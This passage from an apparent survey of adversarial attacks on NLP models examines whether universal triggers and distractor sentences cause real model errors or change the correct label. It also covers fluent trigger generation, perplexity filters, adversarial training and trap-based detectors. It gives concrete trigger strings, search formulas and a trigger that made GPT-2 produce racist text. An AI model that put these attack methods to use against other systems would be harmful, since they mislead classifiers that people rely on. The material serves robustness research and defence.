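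Other triggers, such as "championship", do not negate anything. Adding "championship" reduced the accuracy of a second network, the Decomposable Attention model (DA), from 89.46% to 0.06%. The table gives DA's answers on entailment pairs.

| Word added to the hypothesis | Contradiction (%) | Neutral (%) | Entailment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 8.58 | 89.46 |
| nobody | 99.43 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
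| never | 95.90 | 3.03 | 1.07 |
| sad | 5.31 | 94.19 | 0.50 |
| scared | 4.96 | 94.30 | 0.74 |
| championship | 1.54 | 98.40 | 0.06 |

A trigger that works without negation may still change the correct label by adding a claim that the premise doesn't support. For example, adding "sad" to the hypothesis "People are outdoors" produces the ordinary sentence "Sad people are outdoors". If the premise gives no information about anyone's mood, the correct label is "neutral". Adding "championship" before "players are on a field" can have the same effect.

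DA's answers fit a reading in which the added words are part of the hypothesis. Negative words led it to answer "contradiction", and descriptive words led it to answer "neutral". This could mean that DA read the altered hypotheses sensibly, or that it had learned to link certain words with certain labels.

### Words that give away the label

There is good evidence for the second explanation. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. NLI labels describe how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should have given the classifier little information about the label. It still chose the correct label for 67.0% of the test set, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label.

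The hypotheses reveal their labels because crowdworkers wrote each one to fit a given label and used shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they often described someone as sleeping, which rules out almost any activity, or as naked, which rules out any clothing. Many of the photographs showed dogs, which probably explains why "cat" is common in contradictions. For neutral hypotheses, workers added details that the caption neither confirmed nor ruled out, such as "sad" or "tall".

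Gururangan and colleagues found these words by calculating their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))].

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. Suppose a word appears in 1% of hypotheses and a third of hypotheses are contradictions. If the two were unrelated, 0.33% of hypotheses would be contradictions containing the word, and the PMI would be log 1 = 0. If the actual share is 0.9%, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1, using natural logarithms.

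A very rare word can get a high PMI by chance, for example if it occurs only three times, always in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. The word's counts for the three labels become 103, 100 and 100, which are almost equal, so its PMI is close to zero.

"Nobody" has the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "contradiction" of any word in SNLI. Wallace and colleagues list ten triggers that push models towards that label, and all, including "cats", "aliens" and "zombies", rank in the top 3% of words by PMI. The link between triggers and high PMI is weaker for other labels. "Adoptive", a trigger for "neutral", is only at the 27th percentile.

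They then used high-PMI words instead of searching for triggers. Adding "no" to entailment hypotheses lowered DA's accuracy to 2.26%, "naked" to 3.77%, and "tv" to 1.45%. "Tv" lowered accuracy the most, although it doesn't negate anything.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, found triggers without using any real examples. They generated artificial inputs that a model confidently assigned to one label, then searched for triggers on those inputs. In one version, they generated only hypotheses. One resulting trigger, "zebras", reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% for ESIM and 0.39% for DA. Triggers found using both a premise and a hypothesis were no more effective overall. Since the hypothesis-only search never used a premise, it must have exploited what the model had learned about hypotheses alone.

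A word linked to the correct label can also raise accuracy. When Arockiaraj and colleagues added "because" to neutral hypotheses, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 95.7%. Gururangan and colleagues had noticed that crowdworkers often wrote neutral hypotheses by inventing a cause or purpose, and "because" is common in clauses that state one.

These results explain why the model changes its answer, but they don't establish that the new answer is wrong. A word may be correlated with a label because its meaning usually makes that label correct. In SNLI, "nobody" is correlated with "contradiction" because most captions mention people, and a hypothesis that nobody is there contradicts them. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts make some patterns too common in the dataset without making any individual example incorrect.

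Even adding "zebras" may change the correct label. SNLI's annotators read both sentences as captions for one photograph, so if the premise describes two dogs in a field and the hypothesis begins with "zebras", they could reasonably decide that the hypothesis describes a different picture. The case for a model error is stronger with "tv", because a television could be just out of view, so "contradiction" would be hard to justify. But "neutral" would be defensible, and Wallace and colleagues don't report which wrong label DA chose.

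### Contradictions as a cleaner test

Measuring accuracy on contradiction pairs avoids most of this uncertainty, because a hypothesis that contradicts the premise still does so after a claim is added to it. The premise about the two dogs contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and it also contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting there joyously. The correct label is "contradiction" whether readers ignore the added word or take it seriously, unless the word cancels the original claim, as "not" might.

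These are also the pairs on which triggers had the least effect. The five best words lowered accuracy by an average of 8 points for ESIM, 18 for DA, and 19 for a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, a model that wasn't used to find the words. "Joyously" reduced DA's accuracy from 84.80% to 70.93%, and nearly all its wrong answers were "neutral". Wallace and colleagues suspect that models tend to predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't create this overlap for every pair, because it can't repeat the words of every premise.

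Longer triggers reduce accuracy on contradiction pairs far more than short ones do. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used Wallace and colleagues' search method to find eight-word triggers for ESIM. The trigger for contradictions, "human humans initiate accomplishment energies near objects near", reduced accuracy from 79.83% to 23.02%. It contains no negation, and no plausible reading of it would remove the contradiction, so most of the 57-point loss must be real errors. This is better evidence that triggers fool NLI models than the larger fall, to 0.03%, on entailment pairs.

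### Fact-checking with a similarity objective

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) tried to prevent label changes during the search. They attacked a RoBERTa model trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Given a claim and some evidence, the model classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or insufficient. These labels closely correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral in NLI.

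Atanasova and colleagues first ran the usual search for one-word triggers, which go in front of the claim. Many of the strongest were negation words, such as "nothing" and "nobody". They concluded that these words often reverse the claim's meaning, so a model that then answers "refuted" is correct.

They therefore added a second objective. Another RoBERTa model, trained to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning on a scale up to 5, compared each claim with its altered version. The new search favours words that fool the fact-checker and keep this rating high. Let e be a word's embedding in the fact-checker and o its embedding in the similarity model, with t for the current trigger and w for a candidate. If L and L′ are the losses of the two models, the search picks the word with the lowest value of

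(e_w − e_t)·∇L + (o_w − o_t)·∇L′.

The first term is the replacement rule from Wallace and colleagues' search, and the second applies the same approximation to similarity. Atanasova and colleagues scaled both losses to between 0 and 1, then weighted the fact-checking loss by 0.6 and the similarity loss by 0.4.

The table shows the fact-checker's F1 score, here calculated from the labels it assigns, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for triggers are averages over the ten strongest triggers in each direction.

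| Correct label → label the attacker wants | No trigger | Usual search | With similarity objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported → refuted | .938 | .060 | .702 |
| Supported → not enough information | .938 | .611 | .717 |
| Refuted → supported | .846 | .749 | .778 |
| Refuted → not enough information | .846 | .715 | .779 |
| Not enough information → refuted | .817 | .685 | .780 |
| Not enough information → supported | .817 | .793 | .821 |

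For supported claims pushed towards "refuted", the second objective removed most of the attack's effect. The average similarity rating in this direction rose from 4.27 to 4.63. Among the top three triggers for each of the six directions, the number of negation words fell from 8 of 18 to 1 of 18. (An appendix counts 2 of 18, perhaps because it includes "didn", a fragment of "didn't".)

The original attack may have worked mostly by changing the correct label, and the pattern across labels partly supports this. As in NLI, the triggers were most effective on supported claims, which an extra word can easily make unsupported. They were much less effective on refuted claims, which usually remain refuted even with extra words.

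But the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from label changes, because the second objective also restricts the search. The similarity model favours candidates close to the starting word, so Atanasova and colleagues started from a neutral placeholder instead of "a". When they gave the two losses equal weight, the search tended to keep the starting word. Almost any extra requirement would exclude some effective triggers, including some that don't change the label. It would have been useful to compare against a search whose only extra restriction was a ban on negation words.

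The similarity rating is also an unreliable substitute for human labels. The strongest trigger in the usual search was "only", which reduced F1 on supported claims to .014. Although "only" is not a negation word, it can change a claim's meaning. For example, evidence that Cyprus is a tourist destination does not support the claim "Only Cyprus is a tourist destination." The similarity model gave claims with "only" an average rating of 4.63, the same average as for the supposedly safer triggers. It rated claims with "didn" at 4.99, almost the maximum, although a reader could easily take that fragment as a denial.

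The second objective did not remove every obvious problem either. Its strongest trigger for turning "supported" into "refuted" was "never", which reduced F1 to .048. If the average of .702 covers ten triggers, the other nine average about .77. That is still .16 below the score without a trigger, so words other than "never" also fooled the model. But the loss is much smaller than the original attack suggested.

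### Film reviews

Wallace and colleagues used a list of banned words to keep opinions out of their film review triggers, since an added opinion could change the correct class. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" adds hardly any meaning, since it contains no opinion and no statement that a reader could believe or reject. Few readers would decide that a review calling a film "thoroughly delightful" was negative because these words came first, so most of the 57-point drop in accuracy on positive reviews probably comes from real errors. The other trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", suggests a type of film but not whether the film is good.

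Banning a list of sentiment words does not always keep opinions out of a trigger. Song and colleagues banned sentiment words for the same reason. Singla and colleagues also describe removing them, citing the same list, but their search still returned "useless endurance useless", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. They acknowledge elsewhere that sentiment words are "bound to change sentiment scores". A model may be correct to rate a review lower when the added text contains "useless" twice.

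Arockiaraj and colleagues ran the search without banning opinion words. For positive reviews it returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", which reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 8.6%. For negative reviews it returned "vividly thought-provoking captivating", which reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 9.3%. Accuracy fell well below the 29.1% and 23.6% that Wallace and colleagues reached without opinion words, but this additional drop is the part most likely to come from changing the review's meaning.

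The reviews that resisted "irredeemably disgusting garbage" point the same way. Several mention faults before reaching a favourable verdict, such as one that begins "hardly a masterpiece, but". Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give more weight to what follows "but". If so, it treated the insult as one more fault that the verdict outweighed, which is a sensible way to read a mixed review. (Some other reviews that resisted the trigger were simply very positive.)

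### Planted answers

In reading comprehension, the main risk is that the added text supplies a second correct answer. The SQuAD triggers contain a phrase designed to look like a correct answer. The trigger for "why" questions includes "because: to kill american people". In one example, the question is why Tesla walked, and according to the passage, he walked for exercise.

AddSent's distractor names someone other than Tesla, so a careful reader can tell that it doesn't answer the question. The trigger names nobody, so although a reader could dismiss it as nonsense, they could also take "because" as introducing a second, bizarre reason for Tesla's walks. In that second reading, exercise would still be a correct answer, but the trigger would no longer be clearly irrelevant.

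The words around the phrase make this more likely and also make the attack work. On BiDAF, the planted phrase alone almost never succeeded, and shuffling the words around it almost eliminated the trigger's effect, perhaps because "because" no longer came directly before the phrase. The "where" trigger that Wallace and colleagues shuffled is less likely to change the input's meaning. It contains the words "new york where people where where", which don't place anything in New York, and shuffling made less difference to it. A model that answers "new york" has probably just picked a place name, as its behaviour on questions shortened to "Where?" also suggests.

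Text generation has no fixed correct output, so the standard of an unchanged label doesn't apply to the GPT-2 trigger. Wallace and colleagues checked whether GPT-2 produced racist text simply because the trigger mentions Black people. Explicitly racist statements appeared in 63 of 100 samples when the full trigger was the only input, and in 2 of 100 when the input was only the word for the group. The trigger's effect therefore depended on the whole sequence, most of which is meaningless to a reader.

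### Did anyone ask readers?

The direct way to settle these cases is to show people the altered inputs and ask them for the correct label. Wallace and colleagues, Arockiaraj and colleagues, and Singla and colleagues report no such test. Song and colleagues asked people whether a text looked natural, but not which label it should have. Atanasova and colleagues had people label new claims that a language model had written using the triggers, but not the original claims with a trigger in front.

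The closest evidence comes from Naik and colleagues, whose annotators mostly kept the original labels when tautologies were added. But trigger searches don't require the added words to preserve the label, so this result is weak evidence about triggers such as "nobody" or "championship".

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), one of the larger relabelling efforts, left out added text. The researchers built a benchmark from 14 kinds of attack, which did not include universal triggers, and had five people label each automatically generated example that passed an initial filter. They kept an example only if at least four people agreed and the majority label matched the original. Of the examples that reached this stage, roughly 30–40% were rejected because people disagreed and another 20–30% because the majority chose a different label. The researchers exempted added tautologies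 and web links from this check because they considered them valid by definition.

People also disagreed with many of the expected labels in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a study of attacks that change words in a text. Its 378 participants gave the expected sentiment label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. For two of the nine attacks, their labels matched the expected ones little more often than chance.

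If human readers' accuracy fell by 17 points, that would explain less than a third of the drop in model accuracy that "zoning tapping fiennes" caused on positive reviews. The effect of "nobody" on human labels in NLI is hard to estimate even roughly, because it would depend on the instructions. Annotators told to ignore stray words would probably keep the label "entailment", while those told to judge the sentence exactly as written might well choose "contradiction".

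## Do fluent triggers preserve meaning better than gibberish?

The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" adds hardly any meaning to a review, but its words are rare. Song and colleagues found that they have an average frequency of 14 in a set of film reviews, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. A simple check of word frequency could therefore catch this trigger. A fluent phrase is harder to notice, but it usually has a meaning that may affect the correct answer.

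### Searching among natural phrases

Song and colleagues search for triggers with a text generator, an adversarially regularised autoencoder, so that each candidate resembles something a person might write. One part of the autoencoder learns to turn random noise into vectors like those of real sentences, and another part, the decoder, turns vectors into sentences. Each noise vector n therefore produces a phrase, and a small change to n may produce a different one.

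The search changes n step by step to increase the classifier's loss L on the correct label:

n_new = Π(n + η∇L).

η sets the size of the step, and Π keeps n within a distance of 10 of its starting point. For example, if a step ends 20 away, Π moves n halfway back. Without this limit, the search could reach vectors unlike those used to train the generator, and such vectors tend to produce gibberish.

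Song and colleagues run the search from 256 starting points and choose the phrase with the lowest value of m₁ + 0.05m₂, where m₁ is the classifier's accuracy with the phrase added and m₂ is GPT-2's average loss per word, which is high when the words are unexpected. For example, a phrase that reduces accuracy to 0.20 with a GPT-2 loss of 9 would score 0.65, and one that reduces accuracy to 0.28 with a loss of 7 would score 0.63. The second phrase would be chosen even though it is the weaker attack.

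The table compares some of these phrases with triggers of the same length from Wallace and colleagues' search.

| Correct label | Accuracy without trigger (%) | Fluent phrase | Accuracy (%) | Trigger from the usual search | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 89.00 | a flat explosion empty over | 25.85 | drown soggy mixes soggy timeout | 10.67 |
| Negative review | 82.57 | combined energy efficiency | 19.96 | vividly riveting soar | 9.10 |
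| Entailment | 89.76 | he was jailed | 0.06 | alien spacecraft naked | 0.00 |
| Neutral | 86.52 | there is no | 2.52 | spaceship cats zombies | 0.06 |
| Contradiction | 79.83 | he likes to inspire creativity | 40.07 | mammals tall beings interact near | 13.44 |

The fluent phrases were weaker in every row. Song and colleagues still see no inherent trade-off between naturalness and success. Among their 256 candidates for one attack on negative reviews, accuracy and GPT-2 loss were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.08). But one generator produced all the candidates, so the correlation can't show what an attacker gives up by using that generator.

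When raters compared fluent triggers with triggers from the usual search, they favoured the fluent one in 77.78% of judgements and the other in 10.93%. When they saw a single text and had to decide whether it was natural, they accepted only 44.27% of texts with a fluent trigger, compared with 22.84% of texts with a trigger from the usual search and 83.11% of unaltered texts.

### What the phrases add

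In NLI, a fluent trigger can be more likely than gibberish to change the correct label. Adding "he was jailed" to the start of a hypothesis might produce "He was jailed there are animals outdoors." If the premise gives no information about anyone going to jail, readers who take the added words as a claim should change their label from "entailment" to "neutral." They could more easily dismiss "alien spacecraft naked" as noise, although it also contains words that don't fit the premise.

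Attacking entailment pairs hardly required a search. Song and colleagues also generated 256 fluent phrases at random and kept the most damaging one. With three-word phrases, this reduced accuracy to 0.09% on entailment pairs, but only to 58.02% on contradictions and 66.78% on negative reviews. The most damaging of 256 random word sequences reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.36%. We would expect this if the model treats almost any added words as an unsupported claim, which is often a correct reading of a fluent phrase.

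The other NLI rows are better evidence of errors. Contradictions survive an added claim, so most of the 40-point drop caused by "he likes to inspire creativity" must be real. "There is no" looks more dangerous because it is a negation. But if a premise neither supports nor rules out a claim, it neither supports nor rules out the denial of that claim. Readers who take the phrase as denying the whole hypothesis should therefore still answer "neutral". (The label could change if they apply "no" to just one noun, such as a man whom the premise mentions.)

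For film reviews, the best example of a fluent trigger that expresses no opinion of a film is "combined energy efficiency", which lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 63 points. "A flat explosion empty over" is a less clear case, because "flat" and "empty" are common criticisms of films. The list of banned sentiment words did not exclude either word. It also did not exclude "riveting", so the usual search produced a gibberish trigger that contained praise.

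### Fluent insults and fluent praise

Arockiaraj and colleagues combined the usual search with two requirements for fluency. The three words of a trigger had to follow a common pattern of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The search also penalised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text. For n words, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Arockiaraj and colleagues look for the trigger with the highest value of

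classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity + 5.

The classifier's loss ranged from about 0 to 5 and perplexity from 0 to 100,000, so the small weight puts them on a similar scale. With this weight, the penalty rules out the strangest phrases but makes little difference among the rest, since reducing perplexity from 1,000 to 100 improves the score by only 0.045.

The resulting triggers reduced accuracy from 91% to 4% on positive reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative reviews. The usual search, without the fluency requirements, had reduced it to 9% in both cases, so requiring fluency barely weakened the attack. However, the phrases express clear opinions. Those for positive reviews include "uselessly idiotic teleprompter" and "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and those for negative reviews include "wondrously radiant vitality". People naturally express judgments with an adverb, an adjective and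 a noun, so the added phrases may change a review's sentiment, and many of the changed predictions could be correct.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification*, build triggers by repeatedly masking one position, drawing a replacement from BERT's predictions, and deciding whether to keep it. Raters preferred these triggers to ones from the usual search in 78.6% of comparisons, but that only shows that they looked less odd. One trigger, "genius ensemble plays a variety scripts dealing with disease", made a model misclassify 74.0% of negative reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

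These reviews average 17 words, so the nine added words, including the praise "genius ensemble", make up about a third of the new text. Another nine-word trigger, which contains "absolutely amazing enjoyable", succeeded on 51.3% of negative reviews from IMDB, a film website. Those reviews average 234 words, so the trigger makes up about 4% of the text. Few readers would let three words of praise outweigh a long negative review, so the lower success rate on IMDB is probably better evidence of model errors.

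### Perplexity as a sign of tampering

A defender can also use perplexity to look for added text. Xu and Wang tested a filter that removes each word from the input in turn and measures the perplexity of what remains. If removing a word lowers perplexity by more than a set amount, the filter deletes that word.

Xu and Wang compared their triggers with those from AToP, an earlier method that ignores fluency. On film reviews, the filter reduced the success rate of AToP's seven-token triggers from 87.9% to 39.2%, while the average for Xu and Wang's triggers stayed at about 63%. With five tokens, however, the success rates of both kinds fell by about 21 points. The filter also lowered accuracy on reviews without a trigger by almost 10 points. Some triggers became more effective with the filter, perhaps because it deleted useful words from the reviews.

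Xu and Wang require only that a trigger's words fit together, because no single phrase could fit every input. Their triggers include "Loading Results View" and "References Abstract PowerPoint Tables View", which look like text accidentally copied from a web page. These phrases are more coherent than most gibberish but make no claim about a film, so they nearly avoid the conflict between fluency and preserving meaning. But Xu and Wang acknowledge that human evaluators found that the triggers lacked naturalness.

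Whether such a fragment is harmless also depends on the task. "Related Articles Sega Console Controller" has no bearing on whether a review is favourable. But Xu and Wang also tested their triggers on a model that sorted news articles by topic, where the same words could suggest that an article is about technology.

Low perplexity does not show that a claim's original label is still correct. Atanasova and colleagues measured the average perplexity of supported claims before and after adding the triggers from their fact-checking attack. It was 12.22 without a trigger, 11.66 with "only" and 11.51 with "neither". Both words can make a supported claim unsupported, yet each slightly lowered the average perplexity. A perplexity filter flags unusual wording, so it can miss an ordinary negation that changes the label.

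### Do readers keep the label when the text reads better?

The most direct comparison uses sentences written for individual inputs instead of universal triggers. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) presents two versions of an attack that adds a sentence to a review or a passage. Both convert a sentence into vectors, change them to mislead the model, and convert them back into text. The less fluent version changes each word's vector separately. In one review, it copied a sentence about a café, but turned "not very big" into "thieves very big" and "stay long" into "stay accusing". The other version changes a single vector for the whole sentence, which preserves more of the grammar.

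Raters preferred the more fluent version in 65.67% of comparisons for reviews and 69.50% for reading comprehension, but the more fluent version did no better at preserving people's answers. People identified sentiment with 95% accuracy on the original reviews and 82% on either version. In reading comprehension, their F1 fell from 90.99% to 81.78% with the more fluent version and 82.90% with the other. Each test used only about 100 examples, so it could have missed a difference of a few points.

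Wang and colleagues blame part of the loss in reading comprehension on ties, which they had broken at random. When they instead chose the tied answer closest to the correct one, the score rose from 82.90% to 89.17%. But this rule can only raise the score, and they report no matching figure for the original passages. Ties also don't explain the 13-point drop on reviews, where some of the correct labels may really have changed.

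Attacks that replace words also show little connection between how natural a text looks and whether it keeps its meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, participants suspected that a computer had altered 50.6% of the texts from an attack called BAE, a lower share than for most of the nine attacks. But they gave only 55.4% of BAE's texts the expected label. For TextFooler, they suspected 61.5% of the texts and gave 85.9% the expected label. Across all nine attacks, the two percentages are almost uncorrelated (r is about 0.09).

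BAE uses a language model to find words that fit the context, which may explain its poor result, since "terrible" fits into "a ___ film" as well as "wonderful" does. But fluent text can also keep the correct label. Another attack, FGA, raised the least suspicion of all, at 46.5%, and 84.2% of its texts kept the expected label.

### Claims written around a trigger

Atanasova and colleagues tried to make the attack fluent by generating a new claim around a trigger instead of putting the trigger in front of an existing claim. They trained GPT-2 on fact-checking examples, each with a piece of evidence, a claim and a list of five words. One of the five came from the claim and the other four were random, so GPT-2 learned to pick a word that suited the evidence and build a claim around it. For the attack, they replaced the five words with triggers.

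They trained a separate GPT-2 for each label and kept only claims that contained a trigger and that an NLI model classified as having the intended label. For example, GPT-2 used the trigger "against" to turn evidence that Uganda is in the African Great Lakes region into the claim "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region". The claim is grammatical, but its meaning is unclear, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence refutes it.

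Two annotators rated the quality of 312 such claims on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.48. They also labelled each claim, and a third person settled disagreements. The intended labels matched these human labels with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of only 58.9%. Random labels would score about 33%. Using triggers from the search with a similarity objective raised the score only slightly, from 56.6% to 60.7%.

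In that better half of the sample, 52 claims were supposed to be refuted by their evidence, but annotators gave that label to only 28 claims in total. At least 24 of the 52 therefore had the wrong label, even though the NLI model had approved them all. Some of the mismatch may come from unclear claims, because the annotators often disagreed about labels. Their agreement was 0.38 for labels and 0.54 for quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

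The human labels make it possible to identify the fact-checker's real errors. Its macro F1 was 0.866 on the original claims, 0.635 on claims written with the safer triggers, and 0.534 on claims written with triggers from the usual search. But GPT-2 had replaced the original claims, so this no longer tests the effect of adding text. Atanasova and colleagues also report no scores for GPT-2 claims written without triggers, so it is unclear how much of the drop the triggers caused. The experiment does show that well-written text can get a quality score near the maximum while its label is wrong so often that a person has to check every example.

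## Does training on added text make models robust?

Distractor sentences may mislead models simply because ordinary training data contains so few of them. Jia and Liang therefore trained one copy of BiDAF on the original examples plus copies altered with distractors, and another on the original examples alone. Running the whole attack on every training question would have cost too much, so they made the distractors using only the automatic steps of AddSent, without the crowdworkers who edit and reject sentences.

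The extra training raised F1 on AddSent from 34.8% to 70.4% and lowered it only from 75.8% to 75.1% on ordinary questions. Jia and Liang then made two superficial changes to the attack. The new version, AddSentMod, puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person's name. On AddSentMod, the extra training raised F1 only from 34.3% to 39.2%.

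Jia and Liang suggest that the model had only learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. It could do both without comparing the sentence with the question. But it can't have ignored every last sentence, because its score on ordinary paragraphs barely fell, and some of those have the answer in the last sentence. Perhaps it learned to ignore only last sentences that closely resembled the question.

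### Varying the distractors

Wang and Bansal tested this explanation with AddSentDiverse, which varies the position and the fake answer. They trained their stronger version of BiDAF on three datasets, two of which contained 20% altered examples. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Training data | No distractor | At the end | At the start | Random position | At the start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
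| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

After training on AddSent, the model's score fell 28 points when the distractor moved from the end to the start, and another 5 when the fake answers changed. Training on AddSentDiverse almost eliminated these drops but lowered the score on ordinary questions by about one point.

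Position was the more important of the two shortcuts. A model trained with distractors only at the start scored 79.81% when they were at the start and 60.22% when they were at the end. When training used random positions but kept AddSent's fixed fake answers, unfamiliar fake answers lowered the score by only about 4 points.

Wang and Bansal also marked each word that had a synonym or antonym in the other text, so that the model could more easily distinguish "domestic" from "foreign". With ordinary training, this raised F1 on AddSent by only 2 points, probably because the extra information did little to help the model fit ordinary examples. With AddSentDiverse training, it raised F1 from 76.95% to 78.91% and recovered almost all of the loss on ordinary questions. Of the remaining errors, 63.7% were on questions that the model also got wrong without a distractor.

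Marcus (2024), in *Power in Numbers*, varied the number of distractors instead. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote five distractors for each question, and Marcus trained ELECTRA-small on paragraphs with zero to five of them at the end. The model trained with one distractor scored 84.2% when the test paragraphs also had one at the end, but 34.4% when they had two. With a single distractor at the start, it scored 24.1%, lower than a model trained without distractors. This is what we would expect if the model had learned to skip only the last sentence.

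Training with four or five distractors worked better. F1 stayed above 75% with zero to five distractors at the end of the paragraph, and above 70% with two to five at the start. But with one at the start, F1 was below 40%, which Marcus could not explain. All the models trained on distractors also did worse on ordinary paragraphs than the model trained without them.

### Retraining against triggers

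Arockiaraj and colleagues searched for triggers that made a sentiment model misclassify negative reviews, put these triggers in front of training reviews, and trained the model again. They repeated this for 100 rounds with a new search in each, so the model had to resist more than one fixed phrase.

The best retrained model classified 48.8% of attacked reviews correctly, up from 3.0% before retraining, but still got more than half wrong. The abstract gives the starting figure as 12%, which matches a different experiment. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%.

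In this version, every training review had a trigger. When Arockiaraj and colleagues also kept the unaltered reviews in the training data, accuracy under attack reached only 32.9%, and accuracy without a trigger fell to about 78%. They suggest that the triggers made the training data more varied. But if every review begins with a trigger, the model may also learn to give less weight to opening words. The test on unaltered reviews might not reveal this, because most reviews also express their sentiment later in the text. A better test would use reviews whose only clear opinion comes at the beginning.

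### Later models on the AddSent tests

Pretrained models do better than BiDAF on AddSent even without training on distractors. The 2020 results in the table come from Aspillaga and colleagues, who chose the distractors against each model separately. The 2026 results come from Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh.

| Year | Model | Measure | Original (%) | AddSent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BERT-Large | Accuracy | 82.5 | 55.9 |
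| 2020 | XLNet-Large | Accuracy | 85.2 | 61.6 |
| 2020 | RoBERTa-Large | Accuracy | 85.8 | 61.5 |
| 2026 | ELECTRA-small | Exact match | 78.16 | 53.99 |
| 2026 | ELECTRA-base | Exact match | 85.46 | 68.90 |

The results from the two years are not directly comparable. Jia and Liang's procedure takes the worst result from several versions of each of 1,000 questions. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's test has more than 3,000 examples, so they apparently scored each version separately, which makes the test easier.

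Training on a mixture with 20% AddSent examples raised both models' AddSent scores. ELECTRA-base reached 88.43% on AddSent and 89.97% on ordinary questions. Adding a training objective that rewarded the model for ranking the correct name or date above others of the same type raised its AddSent score to 89.89%. The smaller model reached 66.57% on AddSent, but its score on ordinary questions fell from 78.16% to 62.85%.

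The score of 89.89%, from January 2026, is the latest published result found for AddSent, but it is weak evidence that the model learned to compare distractors with the question. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did not move the distractor or test new fake answers, the two changes that had revealed BiDAF's shortcuts. The training mixture also included 10,570 SQuAD examples, the same number as in the development set from which AddSent's questions come. If they were the same examples, the model was trained on the test questions and their answers.

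An average can also hide failures if some test examples contain no effective distractor. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) reports 62.7% exact match on AddOneSent for a model without distractor training. The model scored 45.3% on the 728 examples that the paper classes as distracting, about two fifths of the test, and 74.7% on the rest.

Training on SQuAD may be part of the problem. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models trained on SQuAD with automatically generated AddSentDiverse distractors. The models' F1 scores fell by 37 to 58 points, with DeBERTa dropping from 93.7% to 46.4%. The general-purpose model text-davinci-003 lost only about 17 points with one worked example in its prompt. This fits Wang and Bansal's argument that SQuAD teaches models to favour sentences that resemble the question, though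 the models also differ greatly in size.

Another kind of adversarial training shifts the embeddings of the training examples slightly, in whatever direction increases the model's loss, instead of adding text. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that this improved ordinary scores but was not an effective defence against AddSent. In *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021), this kind of training raised RoBERTa-base's F1 on AddSent and AddOneSent by about 5 points. A large gain would be surprising, because adding a whole sentence changes a paragraph more than slightly shifting its embeddings does.

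### Detecting or removing the added text

A defender can also try to detect the added text before it affects the answer. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) sets traps for universal triggers. To protect the label "positive", DARCY picks words such as "queen gambit", adds them to some negative training reviews, and labels those reviews "positive". The model learns to associate the words with "positive", so an attacker's search for a trigger tends to find these words or similar ones. A second network learns to recognise the pattern they produce in the model's last layer and flags texts that produce it.

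DARCY detected up to 99% of triggers and in most cases flagged fewer than 2% of clean texts. The model's F1 on clean texts stayed within one point of its original value. But when triggers are rare, even a 2% false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. If 100 of 100,000 reviews contained a trigger, a detector at these rates would catch 99 of them and also flag about 2,000 clean reviews.

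DARCY is weaker against attackers who adapt. When an attacker's search for triggers skipped its 20 best candidates at each step, DARCY with five traps per label caught 85.3% of triggers in film reviews given to BERT, with a false alarm rate of 4.0%. Detection fell sharply when attackers had access to the detector.

DARCY would not help with the Jeff Dean sentence, which did not come from a gradient search. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) describes a method that can be used against distractors like this one. The method scores every sentence on whether it can answer the question and passes only the best one to the model. Its F1 on AddSent was 11.1 points higher than the previous best. On ordinary paragraphs, it lowered F1 from 83.1% to 79.2% for one model and from 79.9% to 78.7% for another.

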